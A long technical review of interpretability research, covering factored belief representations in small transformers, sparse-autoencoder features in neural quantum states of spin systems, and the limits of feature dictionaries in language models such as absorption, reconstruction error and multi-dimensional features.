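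Shai and colleagues also tested whether the factors had separate subspaces. They varied the outputs of one factor while holding those of the other four fixed, and repeated this for each factor. The five factors needed a total of 14 dimensions when taken one at a time and 12 when all of these data were combined, so their subspaces overlapped only slightly. The separation was already present in the token embeddings, the vectors that the network assigns to tokens before its first layer. These had about 12 substantial dimensions, two for each factor with three outputs and three for each factor with four.

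In a second experiment, each factor's transition probabilities depended on the outputs of the factors before it, but the factors remained conditionally independent. The activations settled at 10 dimensions, as the theorem allows. Finding five separate subspaces in this network would therefore not show that the five processes behind the data were independent.

Recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time, gave less clear results. A small one also needed 10 dimensions, but one twice as wide needed about 16, which is still much closer to the factored prediction than to the joint one.

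A different experiment found small but useful interaction terms in token embeddings. Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*, trained transformers with about 4,000 parameters on triplets of tokens that gave the values of a hidden cause and its two effects. They split each token's embedding into a term for the variable, a term for its value and an interaction term. The variable term was by far the largest. Nearly all of the interaction term distinguished the cause from its effects. An interaction makes sense here because a token for the cause gives the cause's value, whereas a token for an effect is only partial evidence about it.

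### Factoring first, adding dimensions later

The third experiment broke conditional independence by replacing each token, with probability ε, with a random one. The replacements correlate the observer's beliefs about the factors, because a random token gives misleading evidence about all of them at once.

A smaller case with two bits shows how. Suppose all four combinations are equally likely at first, and the token shows the true combination half of the time and a random one otherwise. After the token 00, the probabilities are:

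| Bits | True probability | Product of the separate probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 10/16 | 9/16 |
| 01 | 2/16 | 3/16 |
| 10 | 2/16 | 3/16 |
| 11 | 2/16 | 1/16 |

If the first bit turns out to be 1, the token must have been random, so the second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Treating the bits as independent would still put the second bit's chance of being 0 at 75%. If the noise had affected each bit independently, the beliefs would have stayed a product state.

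Shai and colleagues trained networks at noise levels from 0 to 50%. At every level, the activations fell to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They stayed near this number at low noise, but at high noise they later spread into more dimensions, which improved the networks' predictions. Even at the highest noise levels, the final distribution of variance looked more like the one predicted for a factored representation than the one predicted for a joint representation.

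The networks' predictions improved throughout, so factoring harmed them only relative to what a joint representation could have achieved. Shai and colleagues interpret the result as a bias of the learner. Their factored world hypothesis holds that transformers tend to give each factor its own low-dimensional subspace, even when a representation with more dimensions would be more accurate.

However, the noisy data might produce this order of learning without any bias towards factors. In the two-bit example, a token provides 0.45 bits of information about the pair, and the separate probabilities retain 0.38 bits of that. Any learner that makes the largest improvements first would learn the separate probabilities before the correlation.

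The stronger evidence for a bias toward factored representations comes from the wide networks trained on independent factors. These networks have room for either a joint or a factored representation, and both contain the same information and allow equally good predictions. The data therefore do not determine which one a network uses, so its use of the factored one must come from the network or its training.

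Several studies have found a similar order of learning in other data. Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, trained a transformer on Wikipedia text and tested it on artificial versions of the text that kept only interactions among a limited number of tokens. After about 60 passes through the data, its predictions stopped improving on the versions with low-order interactions but continued to improve on the versions with higher-order interactions. In artificial data with interactions among four tokens, the loss first levelled off at the value given by the best description using pairs of tokens, then at the value given by the best description using triples.

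*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) reports that language models, including some that are not transformers, become more sensitive to the statistics of longer word sequences as training continues. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) reports that models learn to predict a token earlier in training if a short stretch of preceding text is enough to determine it. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) finds that transformers trained on arithmetic first learn the output digit with the strongest direct statistical link to the inputs, and later learn the digits that depend on a carry. None of these studies measured factored subspaces, but together they suggest that models commonly learn simple relationships before complex ones.

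So if a researcher finds that a network's features are neatly separable, this may partly reflect how networks learn. The features could be correlated in the data in ways that the network has not learned yet, or that improve its predictions too little to justify extra dimensions.

The opposite risk is that counting dimensions by variance misses correlations. A network could store them in directions where its activations vary little, and these would fall within the 5% of the variance that the count ignores.

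The factors also differ from features as sparse autoencoders define them. A three-state factor occupies a two-dimensional region, where each point represents a different set of probabilities. Directions within a factor's subspace overlap because histories that lead to similar predictions have similar vectors. Shai and colleagues argue that this contradicts an assumption behind sparse autoencoders, that all features would be at right angles if the network had enough dimensions. A dictionary of single directions might split one factor into several entries that depend on each other.

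### Interacting agents

The original study showed which information the activations contain, but not whether the network uses it. *Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with that study, tested this with pairs of agents. Each agent is a machine whose output is the other's input, and the network receives both outputs. If an observer's beliefs about the agents start as a product state, they stay one, even though the agents constantly affect each other.

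The trained transformers again represented the beliefs about each agent linearly. Ehrlich and colleagues then replaced the part of the activations representing one agent with the corresponding part from a different history. The predictions moved about 98% of the way to those that probability theory gives for the new combination of beliefs. The network therefore uses these subspaces, and changing one agent's subspace does not require rewriting the other's. The replacement did not work for every process they tried.

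They also trained networks on groups of two to five agents that passed messages around a ring. The factored representation needs 8 dimensions per agent, while the size of the joint one grows ninefold with each agent added. With three or more agents, the number of dimensions that accounted for 95% of the variance was within one of the factored prediction. The joint representation would have needed 2.5 to 11 times as many dimensions.

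The factored form no longer held when Ehrlich and colleagues hid one agent's outputs, because an observer must then add up the possibilities for the missing token, and a sum of products is usually not a product. In their example, hiding the outputs raised the number of dimensions needed for the exact beliefs from 8 to about 22. The networks' average rose from 16 to 27. The networks did not match the theory closely, but their number of dimensions increased in all ten comparisons. Similarly, averaging over the middle of three spins made the outer two interact. Ordinary text leaves out much of what produced it, so its underlying factors may rarely be exactly conditionally independent.

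Ehrlich and colleagues also prove that one can describe any process with two output streams as a pair of agents in feedback, but this saves dimensions only if the agents are simple. A process may have several such descriptions, and which one a transformer learns is an open question.

### Evidence from language models

All these networks are small and learned from artificial data. In Shai and colleagues' processes, a factor's predictive vector contains the same information as the probabilities of its next output, so their results cannot show whether a network represents hidden states or only forecasts the next output.

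Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, addressed both problems with six existing language models. They gave the models long sequences of letters from 40 hidden Markov models, most of them designed so that the hidden states contain more information than the next-letter probabilities. After thousands of letters, a linear formula recovered the predictive vector from the activations, explaining 83% to 99% of its variance at the best layer. Changing this part of the activations changed the predictions as expected. But each sequence came from a single process, so the experiment did not test whether language models factor.

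*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) used more realistic data. A language model wrote ordinary text while Jerpelea pushed its activations along one of eight feature directions. The directions were arranged in a ring, and a hidden process switched between neighbouring ones. A new 110-million-parameter network trained on this text learned to track which direction was active. A linear formula explained 49% of the variance in the ideal observer's beliefs. The figure was 41% for a comparison network trained on text with random switches between the eight directions, so most of the fit did not depend on learning the order of the ring. This experiment also had only one hidden variable.

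The closest attempt to find several factors in a language model is *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026). Its method takes a dictionary of features, groups entries whose directions lie near a common subspace, and checks whether the activations in that subspace look like a set of probabilities. On a small transformer trained on five known factors, the method found all five without being told what they were, and explained 61% of the variance in their predictive vectors on average. In Google's language model Gemma-2-9B, it found 13 candidate groups. Five of these groups predicted the next token better as a whole than their best single entry did. None of the three random groups used for comparison did. Only one of the five also gave a promising result when Levinson intervened on it, and Levinson describes the evidence as preliminary.

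None of these studies compares factored and joint representations in a language model. Shai and colleagues expect large models to factor even more strongly, because each added factor multiplies the number of dimensions a joint representation needs. But calculating what either representation predicts requires knowing the factors, and nobody knows them for ordinary text.

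## Features found in a network that represents interacting spins

Shai and colleagues knew the factors behind their data because they had designed those factors. A network can also represent a quantum system of spins whose interactions physicists can write down exactly. Researchers can then check whether the network's features match anything physical, and whether those features are separable even though the spins interact.

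### A network trained only on energy

A neural quantum state is a network that represents a wavefunction. It takes one configuration of the system, such as a list of which spins point up and which point down, and outputs the amplitude ψ of that configuration. The squared magnitude of ψ gives the configuration's probability. A ring of 40 spins has 2⁴⁰ configurations, about 1.1 trillion, but a network with about 100,000 weights can compute the amplitude of any of them.

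In *Mechanistic Interpretability and Causal Feature Steering of Neural Quantum States*, Qi and Earls (2026) used a small transformer that processes spins in order, as a language model processes text. For each spin, it outputs a phase and the probability of "up", given the spins before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole configuration.

Their first system was the transverse-field Ising model, on a ring of 40 spins with the Hamiltonian

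H = −J Σ σᵢᶻσᵢ₊₁ᶻ − h Σ σᵢˣ

The first term favours neighbouring spins that point the same way along the z axis. The second term represents a magnetic field along the x axis, which tends to flip them. If J is 1, the spins mostly line up when h is below 1 and are disordered when h is above 1.

The training uses no examples. It draws configurations from the network, estimates the average energy and adjusts the weights to lower it. A configuration σ contributes

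−J Σ σᵢσᵢ₊₁ − h Σ ψ(σ with spin i flipped)/ψ(σ)

so the estimate needs its amplitude and those of the 40 configurations that differ from it by one flip. As with helium's trial wavefunctions, the lower the average energy, the closer it is to the exact one. No other physical quantity is a training target.

### Features that track physical quantities

After training, Qi and Earls drew 20,000 configurations and recorded the last layer's activations, which have 64 numbers for each spin. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 256 dictionary entries on these activations. Then they averaged each entry's strength over all sites and looked for the entry whose average best correlated with a known quantity.

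The magnetization M is the average of the spins, counting up as +1 and down as −1. The half-chain correlator C is the average product of each spin and the one opposite it on the ring. Qi and Earls also studied the Heisenberg antiferromagnet on a 6 × 6 square lattice, where neighbours tend to point opposite ways. For this model they used the staggered magnetization, which is the average of the spins after reversing the sign of every other one in a chessboard pattern.

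| System | Quantity | Size of the best correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Ising ring, disordered (h = 1.5) | M | 0.99 |
| Ising ring, critical point (h = 1) | Absolute value of M | 0.98 |
| Ising ring, ordered (h = 0.5) | C | 0.97 |
| Heisenberg lattice | Staggered magnetization | 0.97 |

The last two correlations are negative, so those features strengthen as the quantity falls. In a further test, the ring started with all its spins down and evolved in time. One feature followed M throughout, with a correlation above 0.92.

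In an untrained network, the best correlation with M was only 0.16. This doesn't show that an untrained network lacks the information, because the transformer's first step adds to each position a fixed vector multiplied by that position's spin, and later layers only add to the result. The comparison suggests that training makes the magnetization prominent enough for a sparse autoencoder to pick out.

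Two of the matches do not require a feature that relates one spin to another. M is an average of single spins, so a feature that marked every up spin would match it perfectly after averaging over sites. The staggered magnetization is also a sum of single spins, but a feature that matches it has to combine a spin's direction with its position.

For two spins, the absolute value of M is ½ + ½σ₁σ₂, which is 1 minus the XOR function and, unlike M, has no single-spin term. In the exact ground state of the ring, every configuration is as likely as the configuration with all its spins reversed. The value of one spin therefore gives no information about the absolute value of M or about C, yet a single feature tracks each of them closely.

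The feature may match C by tracking how many spins disagree with the majority, without comparing opposite sides of the ring. At h = 0.5, the exact solution for a very long chain gives a magnetization of (1 − h²)^(1/8), or 0.965. In a ring of 40 spins, that corresponds to an average of only 0.7 spins that disagree with the majority. Unless two such spins are exactly opposite each other, C equals 2|M| − 1. Such a feature would still relate each spin to the others, because the majority depends on all of them.

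Qi and Earls do not discuss separability, but their results are relevant to it. The dictionary's features are approximately separable in representation, even though the Hamiltonian couples the spins. This is possible because one feature can represent a relation among many spins. Finding separate features in a network is therefore not evidence that the system it models has separate parts.

In a mean-field system, one collective quantity can carry all of the interaction. Ballar Trigueros, Mendes-Santos and Heyl (2024), in *Simplicity of mean-field theories in neural quantum states*, studied an Ising model in which every spin interacts equally with every other. Because of this symmetry, a network needs only the sum of the spins, S, as its input. With a single weight W, it gives the amplitude

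ψ = cosh(WS)

Ballar Trigueros and colleagues prove that in the ordered phase this becomes exact as the number of spins grows. The magnetization is tanh(2W), where W is the weight. The same network still works if the interaction weakens with distance r as 1/r^α and α is at most 1. With larger α, an error remains however large the system is. The ring that Qi and Earls studied, where only neighbours interact, is the limit of very large α, so the magnetization alone cannot give its wavefunction.

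Finding a feature for the magnetization also leaves most of the network unexplained. Döschl and Bohrdt distinguish characterizing a quantum state from representing it. One or two simple averages can identify a magnet's phase, but computing every amplitude may require products of many spins. Qi and Earls looked only for the feature that best matched each quantity they had chosen, and they do not claim that features and physical quantities correspond one to one. It is unknown what the other features in the dictionary contribute.

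### Changing one feature at a time

To test whether the network uses these features, Qi and Earls multiplied the strength of one feature by a constant and left the others unchanged. They then rebuilt the activations and passed them to the output. As the constant grew, the matching quantity shifted smoothly in one direction in both the Ising ring and the Heisenberg lattice. In the ring, the energy changed by less than 0.02%.

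The feature therefore affects the output, but the shifts in the ring were modest. Qi and Earls reused configurations drawn from the original network and reweighted them to represent the altered one. This is reliable only if the two networks give configurations similar probabilities, so they kept the effective sample size above 90% of the full sample. That threshold limits the shift in M or C to about a third of its standard deviation across configurations.

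The small change in energy is also weak evidence that the intervention affected nothing else, because near the ground state the energy error grows only as the square of the error in the state. For example, the Hartree–Fock approximation for helium gives nearly the right energy but the wrong probabilities for pairs of electron positions.

Changing one feature cannot show whether two features interact, because that test requires all four measurements in the formula for I. The network computes its scores for "up" and "down" as weighted sums of the last layer's activations, and the difference between these scores is the logarithm of the odds. Given the earlier spins, the effects of two last-layer features on this difference must therefore add exactly, although their effects on the probabilities generally do not.

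The effects can add in this way because the earlier layers have already combined the spins. Through attention, a last-layer feature can depend on every spin up to that point, much like the attention-based orbitals described earlier. Testing pairs of features in an earlier layer would show more about how the network handles interactions. Qi and Earls examined only the last layer and suggest a layer-by-layer study as future work.

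### Variables in which the Ising ring does not interact

The spins in the Ising ring interact, but a change of variables called the Jordan–Wigner transformation lets us describe the same ring as a collection of particles that do not interact. *The quantum Ising chain for beginners* (Mbeng, Russomanno and Santoro, 2020) explains the transformation step by step.

The first step is to treat each site as empty if its spin points along the field and as occupied by one particle if its spin points against it. If nⱼ is the number of particles on site j, then σⱼˣ = 1 − 2nⱼ, so the field term depends only on the number of particles.

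Next, require the particles to obey the same sign rule as electrons, which makes them fermions. Spins on different sites do not obey this rule, so the translation needs a correcting sign:

σⱼᶻ = Kⱼ(cⱼ† + cⱼ), where Kⱼ = (1 − 2n₁)(1 − 2n₂)…(1 − 2nⱼ₋₁)

Here cⱼ† adds a particle to site j and cⱼ removes one. The sign Kⱼ is +1 if the earlier sites hold an even number of particles and −1 if they hold an odd number.

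In the product σⱼᶻσⱼ₊₁ᶻ, the signs from all sites before j cancel. The remaining terms move a particle to a neighbouring site, or create or remove a pair of particles on neighbouring sites. Each term contains two operators, each either c or c†, whereas a repulsion between particles would need four. A Hamiltonian with only two such operators per term reduces to a problem for one particle at a time.

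Finally, replace the sites with waves that run around the ring. The wave with wavenumber k is coupled only to the wave with wavenumber −k, which leaves a two-by-two matrix for each pair. Solving these matrices gives independent modes with energies

ε_k = 2√(J² + h² − 2Jh cos k)

The ground-state energy is minus the sum of ε_k over the positive values of k, which for 40 spins are π/40, 3π/40 and so on up to 39π/40. With h = J, these 20 terms give −50.94J. When the Hamiltonian is written in terms of the spins, the same energy is the lowest eigenvalue of a matrix with 1.1 trillion rows. Exciting a mode adds exactly ε_k to the total, regardless of which other modes are excited, just as the electrons' energies would add in helium if the electrons did not repel each other.

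Both descriptions of the ring are exact. Whether its parts interact therefore has no answer until one chooses the parts.

The new variables simplify the energy but make other quantities more complicated. Because of the sign Kⱼ, a single spin along the z axis now involves every site before it. Mbeng and colleagues express the average product of two such spins as a determinant with as many rows as there are steps between them. Qi and Earls found a single feature for the half-chain correlator, which in these variables requires a 20 × 20 determinant for a ring of 40 spins.

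Their experiment does not show whether the network also represents the independent modes. A list of up and down spins does not determine which modes are excited, so comparing features with M and C would not have revealed those modes.

### Why the Heisenberg lattice lacks this escape

In the Heisenberg model, neighbouring spins interact along all three axes. The Jordan–Wigner transformation turns the interaction along one of these axes into a term proportional to

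(nᵢ − ½)(nⱼ − ½)

for each pair of neighbours. This contains four of the operators c and c†, and in an antiferromagnet it makes particles on neighbouring sites repel each other. Even a one-dimensional Heisenberg chain has this term.

Derzhko's *Jordan–Wigner fermionization for spin-1/2 systems in two dimensions* describes a second difficulty, which arises on a two-dimensional lattice. The correcting signs depend on numbering the sites in some order. If we number a 6 × 6 lattice column by column, neighbours within a column are consecutive, but sideways neighbours have five other sites between them in this order. The signs from those five sites do not cancel, so the term that moves a particle sideways depends on which of them are occupied. Derzhko describes approximations that replace the occupations in these signs with their average, ½, which is again a mean field.

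Qi and Earls found a feature for the staggered magnetization in the Heisenberg model, which this transformation does not simplify, so their method does not depend on the hidden simplicity of the Ising ring.

The failure of one transformation does not rule out others. *Optimal free descriptions of many-body theories* (2016) defines the interaction distance, which measures how far a ground state is from the closest state of non-interacting particles. It compares the two states by their pattern of entanglement, the quantum correlation between parts of a system. A follow-up, *Quantifying the effect of interactions in quantum many-body systems* (2018), allows the non-interacting particles to be nonlinear combinations of the original ones, which goes well beyond choosing different orbitals.

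By this measure, a state can be close to a non-interacting one even when repulsion is strong. In the one-dimensional Hubbard model, electrons repel each other when they are on the same site. The follow-up reports that for certain chain lengths, the interaction distance of the model's ground state appears to approach zero as the chain grows, however strong the repulsion is. Some other ground states reach the largest possible distance, so even the best choice of new particles describes them poorly. Researchers can also choose the parts of a neural network so that they interact less, but these examples suggest that how well this works will depend on the network.

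## Feature dictionaries in language models

No one has an exact description of ordinary text, like the one physicists have for spins, to check a network's features against. Researchers therefore judge a sparse autoencoder's dictionary by how well it reconstructs the activations and how easily people can understand its entries.

### What a dictionary assumes

Describing a model with a dictionary assumes separability in representation, meaning that each activation vector is roughly a sum of a few directions. It also assumes that a person can understand each direction separately. It does not assume separability in effects or statistics.

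Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, give evidence that features add in a network's activations. They passed images of an elephant, a pink ball, and both together through a vision network. The sum of the activations for the two separate images was similar to the activations for the combined image. Over ten such examples, the similarity was significantly above a baseline for the activations but not for the raw pixels. The test was small, and the similarity measure ignores vector length.

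They also offer a theoretical argument. Suppose that hidden variables, such as "an elephant is present", generate the data through some unknown function. If that function is invertible and every variable matters for the network's task, a network trained to classify the data should represent the variables linearly. If only a few variables are nonzero at a time, compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, gives conditions for recovering them. Real networks may not meet these conditions, but the argument makes it reasonable to look for a sparse sum.

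It can be hard to judge whether a person really understands an entry. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, describe a feature that is active at the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "the word 'stop'" scores highly on one automatic test because it covers every case where the feature is active, even though it also covers many where it is not.

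A much stronger claim is that a network's whole computation consists of operations on such features, so that a complete list of them would explain the model. Critics call this the strong feature hypothesis. If it were true, one could in principle check a model's safety by searching the list for dangerous features. But finding many features that are directions does not show that everything in the network is a direction. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) reports the argument that the evidence supports only a weak form of the hypothesis, in which some features are directions and others may not be.

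Critics also object that some variables have no meaning outside the computation that uses them. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but it would be hard to tell what the counter stood for by comparing it with the program's inputs and outputs. Another objection is that a feature for Arabic text shows that the model recognizes Arabic but not how it does so.

A system can also act on knowledge that it does not store in any one place. A chess program may choose one move over another based on a search through thousands of positions. It stores the choice in a variable, but the reasons for it are spread across the search.

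A larger dictionary does not always bring more understanding. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct any activations perfectly, with a single active entry for each, without revealing any structure.

These objections show that finding more features cannot confirm the strong hypothesis. They concern what is possible, so they do not establish how much of a real language model fits it.

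### Animals and attributes

Researchers have debated an example in which a dictionary fails even though every feature is a direction and the network reads each one linearly. Suppose a language model has 1,000 features for animals, such as "elephant" and "parrot", and 50 for attributes, such as size and furriness. It keeps them all in the same 50-dimensional space. The attribute directions **u**ⱼ have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Each animal direction **f**ᵢ also has length 1 and is a mixture of attributes:

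**f**ᵢ = Σⱼ mᵢⱼ**u**ⱼ

A typical mᵢⱼ has a size of about 1/√50, or 0.14. If the animal directions are otherwise random, any two of them also overlap by about 0.14, so the model can distinguish the animals as long as few appear at once.

When an elephant is present with strength 1, the activations **a** equal the elephant direction. Projecting them onto that direction gives 1, and projecting them onto the size direction gives the elephant's size. Some parts of the model use the first projection, for instance to recall facts about elephants. Others use the second, perhaps in a calculation that also applies to houses. The model therefore uses both sets of features.

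Now try to build one dictionary from all 1,050 directions, with each strength equal to the value that the model reads. Two attributes are enough to show the problem. Let the elephant have 0.8 for size and 0.6 for greyness. The three strengths are then 1, 0.8 and 0.6, and the sum is

1 × (0.8, 0.6) + 0.8 × (1, 0) + 0.6 × (0, 1) = (1.6, 1.2)

The animal features alone add up to the activations **a**, and so do the attribute features alone, so adding both sets together gives twice the activations. The same happens with 50 attributes.

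Halving every strength corrects the sum, but then the strengths no longer match the values the model uses. A part of the model that reads only the elephant direction would appear to get half its input from the elephant entry and half from 50 attribute entries. Leaving the attributes out of the dictionary makes anything that uses size appear to depend on all 1,000 animals, while leaving out the animals makes every fact about elephants appear to depend on 50 attributes.

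One objection is that the attributes are the true units and "elephant" is only a name for a common combination of them, since an elephant in this model cannot exist apart from its attributes. Defenders of the example reply that some combinations are special because parts of the model use them, and that a description in terms of attributes hides this. By the same reasoning, one could call the neurons the true units, since every direction is a combination of neurons. The model can also represent a tiny elephant by adding the direction for "tiny", which changes the elephant reading by only about 0.14.

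The example still holds if each animal direction also has its own component in 50 new dimensions unrelated to the attributes. A dictionary that includes both animals and attributes still counts the attribute part of each animal twice.

This model is invented, and no one knows how often real ones resemble it. It shows that two assumptions are easy to confuse: that the network reads each feature along a direction, and that the activations are the sum of all the features. Chemists can also choose among several sets of orbitals, but they use one set at a time and never add the sets together. The example is one reason for methods that decompose a network's weights instead of its activations.

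### What the reconstruction leaves out

Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary with 16 million entries on GPT-4's activations. They then replaced the activations at one layer with the dictionary's reconstruction and ran the rest of the model. Its predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with 10% of the computation used to train GPT-4.

By a more common measure, the same dictionary scored 98.2%. That measure is

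(L₀ − L_d)/(L₀ − L)

where L is the model's normal loss, L_d is its loss with the dictionary in place, and L₀ is its loss when all the activations at that layer are set to zero. Zeroing a layer ruins the predictions, so L₀ is very large and almost any reconstruction scores well. If zeroing raised the loss by 10 units (an invented figure), a score of 98.2% would still leave an increase of 0.18. Since loss falls slowly as computing power grows, a small increase can undo most of a model's training.

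A larger dictionary reduces the error, but perhaps not to zero. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the errors of GPT-4 dictionaries of many sizes, and the fit was much better when the formula included a term that does not shrink as entries are added. In their formula, the error levels off at about 20% of the variance with 32 entries active at a time, and at about 18% with 128. These are extrapolations, but they suggest that the activations contain something other than sparse features, possibly noise.

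Engels and colleagues studied the error using published dictionaries for three language models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They fitted a linear formula that predicts the error from the activations, then tested it on about 97,000 new activation vectors. It explained between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, depending on the dictionary. If a dictionary lacks a feature represented as a direction, the error from that omission should be close to a linear function of the activations. Some of the predictable error may therefore consist of features that a larger dictionary would include.

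The part of the error that the formula could not predict, which Engels and colleagues call nonlinear error, stayed about the same in middle layers as the dictionaries grew, as long as the number of active entries was fixed. A new dictionary trained on the nonlinear error reconstructed its target less well than one trained on the linear part, and its entries were harder to interpret. Both the linear and nonlinear parts worsened the model's predictions in proportion to their size. A slower method of choosing the strengths reduced the nonlinear error only slightly, while using the output of dictionaries from earlier layers reduced it more.

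The study did not test whether nonlinear error comes from interactions between features, which a description by separate features would miss. If it does, the error is comparable to correlation energy, but noise and wrongly chosen dictionary entries can also produce it.

The share of variance explained, another common measure, can be even more misleading. In many language models, a few activations are enormous. Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that a single direction accounts for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the models they studied. A dictionary that reproduces this direction gets a high score almost regardless of what else it captures. Their dictionaries for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance in all other directions. The problem is milder in Gemma Scope 2, a set of dictionaries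 from Google DeepMind, where leaving out the dominant direction roughly doubles the unexplained share.

### Interactions that come from the dictionary

Rewarding sparsity can change what the dictionary entries represent. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" and the word "short" by perpendicular directions **s** and **t**, each of length 1. The activations for "short" are then **s** + **t**, which takes two dictionary entries. If the dictionary replaces **t** with an entry that points along **s** + **t**, it needs only one. The reconstruction is still perfect, and the sum of the strengths falls from 2 to √2, which lowers the training loss. But the entry for "starts with S" is now inactive for "short", even though the word starts with S. David Chanin and colleagues found this effect in dictionaries for language models and named it feature absorption.

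In this example, the model simply adds the two features. In the dictionary, however, the strength of the first-letter entry is

S × (1 − T)

where S is 1 if the word starts with S, and T is 1 if the word is "short". This contains the product of S and T. Someone who studied only the dictionary would find an interaction that is absent from the model's representation, just as cutting off a sum of determinants makes distant helium atoms appear to interact.

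A larger dictionary may make absorption worse. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries on Alibaba's Qwen3 models. A dictionary with 65,000 entries for the outputs of attention layers preserved the model's performance less reliably than one with 16,000. They suggest absorption and the splitting of features into finer ones as possible reasons, but did not measure either.

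Dictionaries trained on the same activations also differ from each other. Paulo and Belrose compared two dictionaries for Llama-3-8B that started from different random weights and found that they shared only about 30% of their features. Delisle and Tan later ran the same kind of test on ten models, counting two features as the same if the cosine of the angle between their directions was at least 0.7. By this standard, dictionaries for the same model shared roughly half of their features.

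Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much the model's loss rose when they set each feature to zero. In five of the ten models, the highest-ranked features were unexpectedly less reproducible than features chosen at random. On average, between 43.5 and 48 of the top 50 features had no match in another dictionary, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random features.

The cause was again the dominant direction. Call it **v**. A single entry can reproduce it, but so can two:

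**v** = ½(**v** + **u**) + ½(**v** − **u**)

for any other direction **u**. Many recent sparse autoencoders limit only the number of active entries, so neither solution has an advantage, and each training run divides **v** in its own way.

Setting one of the two entries to zero leaves half of **v** and a piece of **u** that was never in the activations. To see which change did the damage, Delisle and Tan removed only the parts of the top entries that lie outside the dominant direction. In four models, this caused 88% to 100% of the original damage. The entries therefore seem to rank as important mainly because they cancel parts of each other. Many researchers choose features to study by ranking them by single removals, but such a ranking can mostly reflect interactions that the dictionary introduced.

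A small penalty on the total strength mostly fixes this. If all directions have length 1, reproducing **v** takes a total strength of √2 with the two entries above, but only 1 with a single entry. In GPT-2, such a penalty raised the share of the top 50 features that recurred in another dictionary from 6.4% to 94.9% and hardly changed the reconstruction. Removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards also worked well. Even then, only 44% to 68% of all features recurred, so the dominant direction explains the disagreement about important features but not most of the remaining disagreement.

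Different dictionaries may still agree on the space their entries cover together. In *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) compared dictionaries of a different type that varied only in how strongly training rewarded sparsity. Individual entries agreed by 15% to 50%, but the spaces they spanned agreed by more than 90% when the rewards were similar. Dooms and colleagues conclude that researchers should worry less about which decomposition is true and more about which one people can interpret. Mixing orbitals leaves the determinant exactly the same, but two dictionaries usually have different errors, so they are not just two descriptions of one approximation.

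### Features with more than one dimension

Some features cannot be represented by a single direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels et al., 2024) defines when a feature needs several dimensions. A multi-dimensional feature is reducible if shifting and changing the axes can split it into lower-dimensional parts that are either statistically independent or never occur together. Otherwise, it is irreducible.

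Suppose a plane in the activations has one axis for a text's language and another for its tone. If the two vary independently, the plane is reducible. A plane is also reducible if one axis is nonzero only for dates and the other only for names.

The seven days of the week, placed at equal angles around a circle with coordinates x = cos θ and y = sin θ, form an irreducible feature. The two coordinates are uncorrelated, but they are not independent, because x² + y² = 1 and so x determines y up to its sign. Rotating the axes does not make them independent. If the coordinates never occurred together, every day would have to lie on one of two lines, but two lines can pass through at most four of the seven points.

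Real activations are noisy, so the test uses two numbers. One is the smallest mutual information between the coordinates over all rotations of the axes. The other is the largest share of points that lie in a narrow band around any one line. A feature counts as irreducible if the mutual information is high under every rotation and no band holds many of the points.

Engels et al. grouped dictionary entries with similar directions and applied the test to each group. They found circles for the days of the week and the months of the year in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B used circles like these to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday, and changing the position on the circle changed the answer.

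An ordinary dictionary can reconstruct the circle of days perfectly with seven entries, one for each day. But the list of entries does not show that the days are in order, or that "two days later" is the same 103-degree rotation from any starting day, so the calculation looks like a table of separate facts.

Irreducibility is a statistical property and does not determine how features affect the output. For example, two independent inputs to XOR count as reducible, even though the effect of each on the output depends on the other.

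The dictionaries of Dooms and colleagues, called bilinear autoencoders, can represent a circle with a single entry. An entry in a sparse autoencoder measures how far the activations extend along one direction. An entry in a bilinear autoencoder can combine squared projections, for example

(**w**₁·**a**)² + (**w**₂·**a**)²

This sum is the same for every day on a circle around the origin, so the entry detects that the text mentions a day of the week. The position within the plane shows which day.

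In a small Qwen 3.5 model, entries that combined a few directions reconstructed the activations better than entries limited to one. Five dimensions captured most of these combined entries well. Entries with no limit reconstructed the activations best, but most used so many dimensions that they would be hard to interpret. The study does not test whether changing an entry changes the model's behaviour, so it is unclear whether the model uses the shapes the study found.

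### Adding products of features

Another way to extend a dictionary is to keep one direction per feature and add interaction terms:

**a** ≈ Σ cᵢ**f**ᵢ + Σ cᵢcⱼ**g**ᵢⱼ

The vector **g**ᵢⱼ is the change that appears only when features i and j are both active. A dictionary with 16,384 features has about 134 million pairs, so in practice the vectors **g**ᵢⱼ have to share a much smaller set of adjustable numbers.

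Better reconstruction alone would not show that product terms are necessary. If features are either present or absent, a product of two of them is equivalent to an extra entry for "both", as in the four-neuron code for A and B. The case for product terms therefore depends on whether they reduce how many numbers are needed or make the entries easier to understand.

Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, added product terms to a dictionary with 50,000 features for OpenLLaMA-3B, a small language model. Each feature i has a list of 300 numbers **v**ᵢ, and the method computes

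½[(Σ cᵢ**v**ᵢ)² − Σ (cᵢ**v**ᵢ)²]

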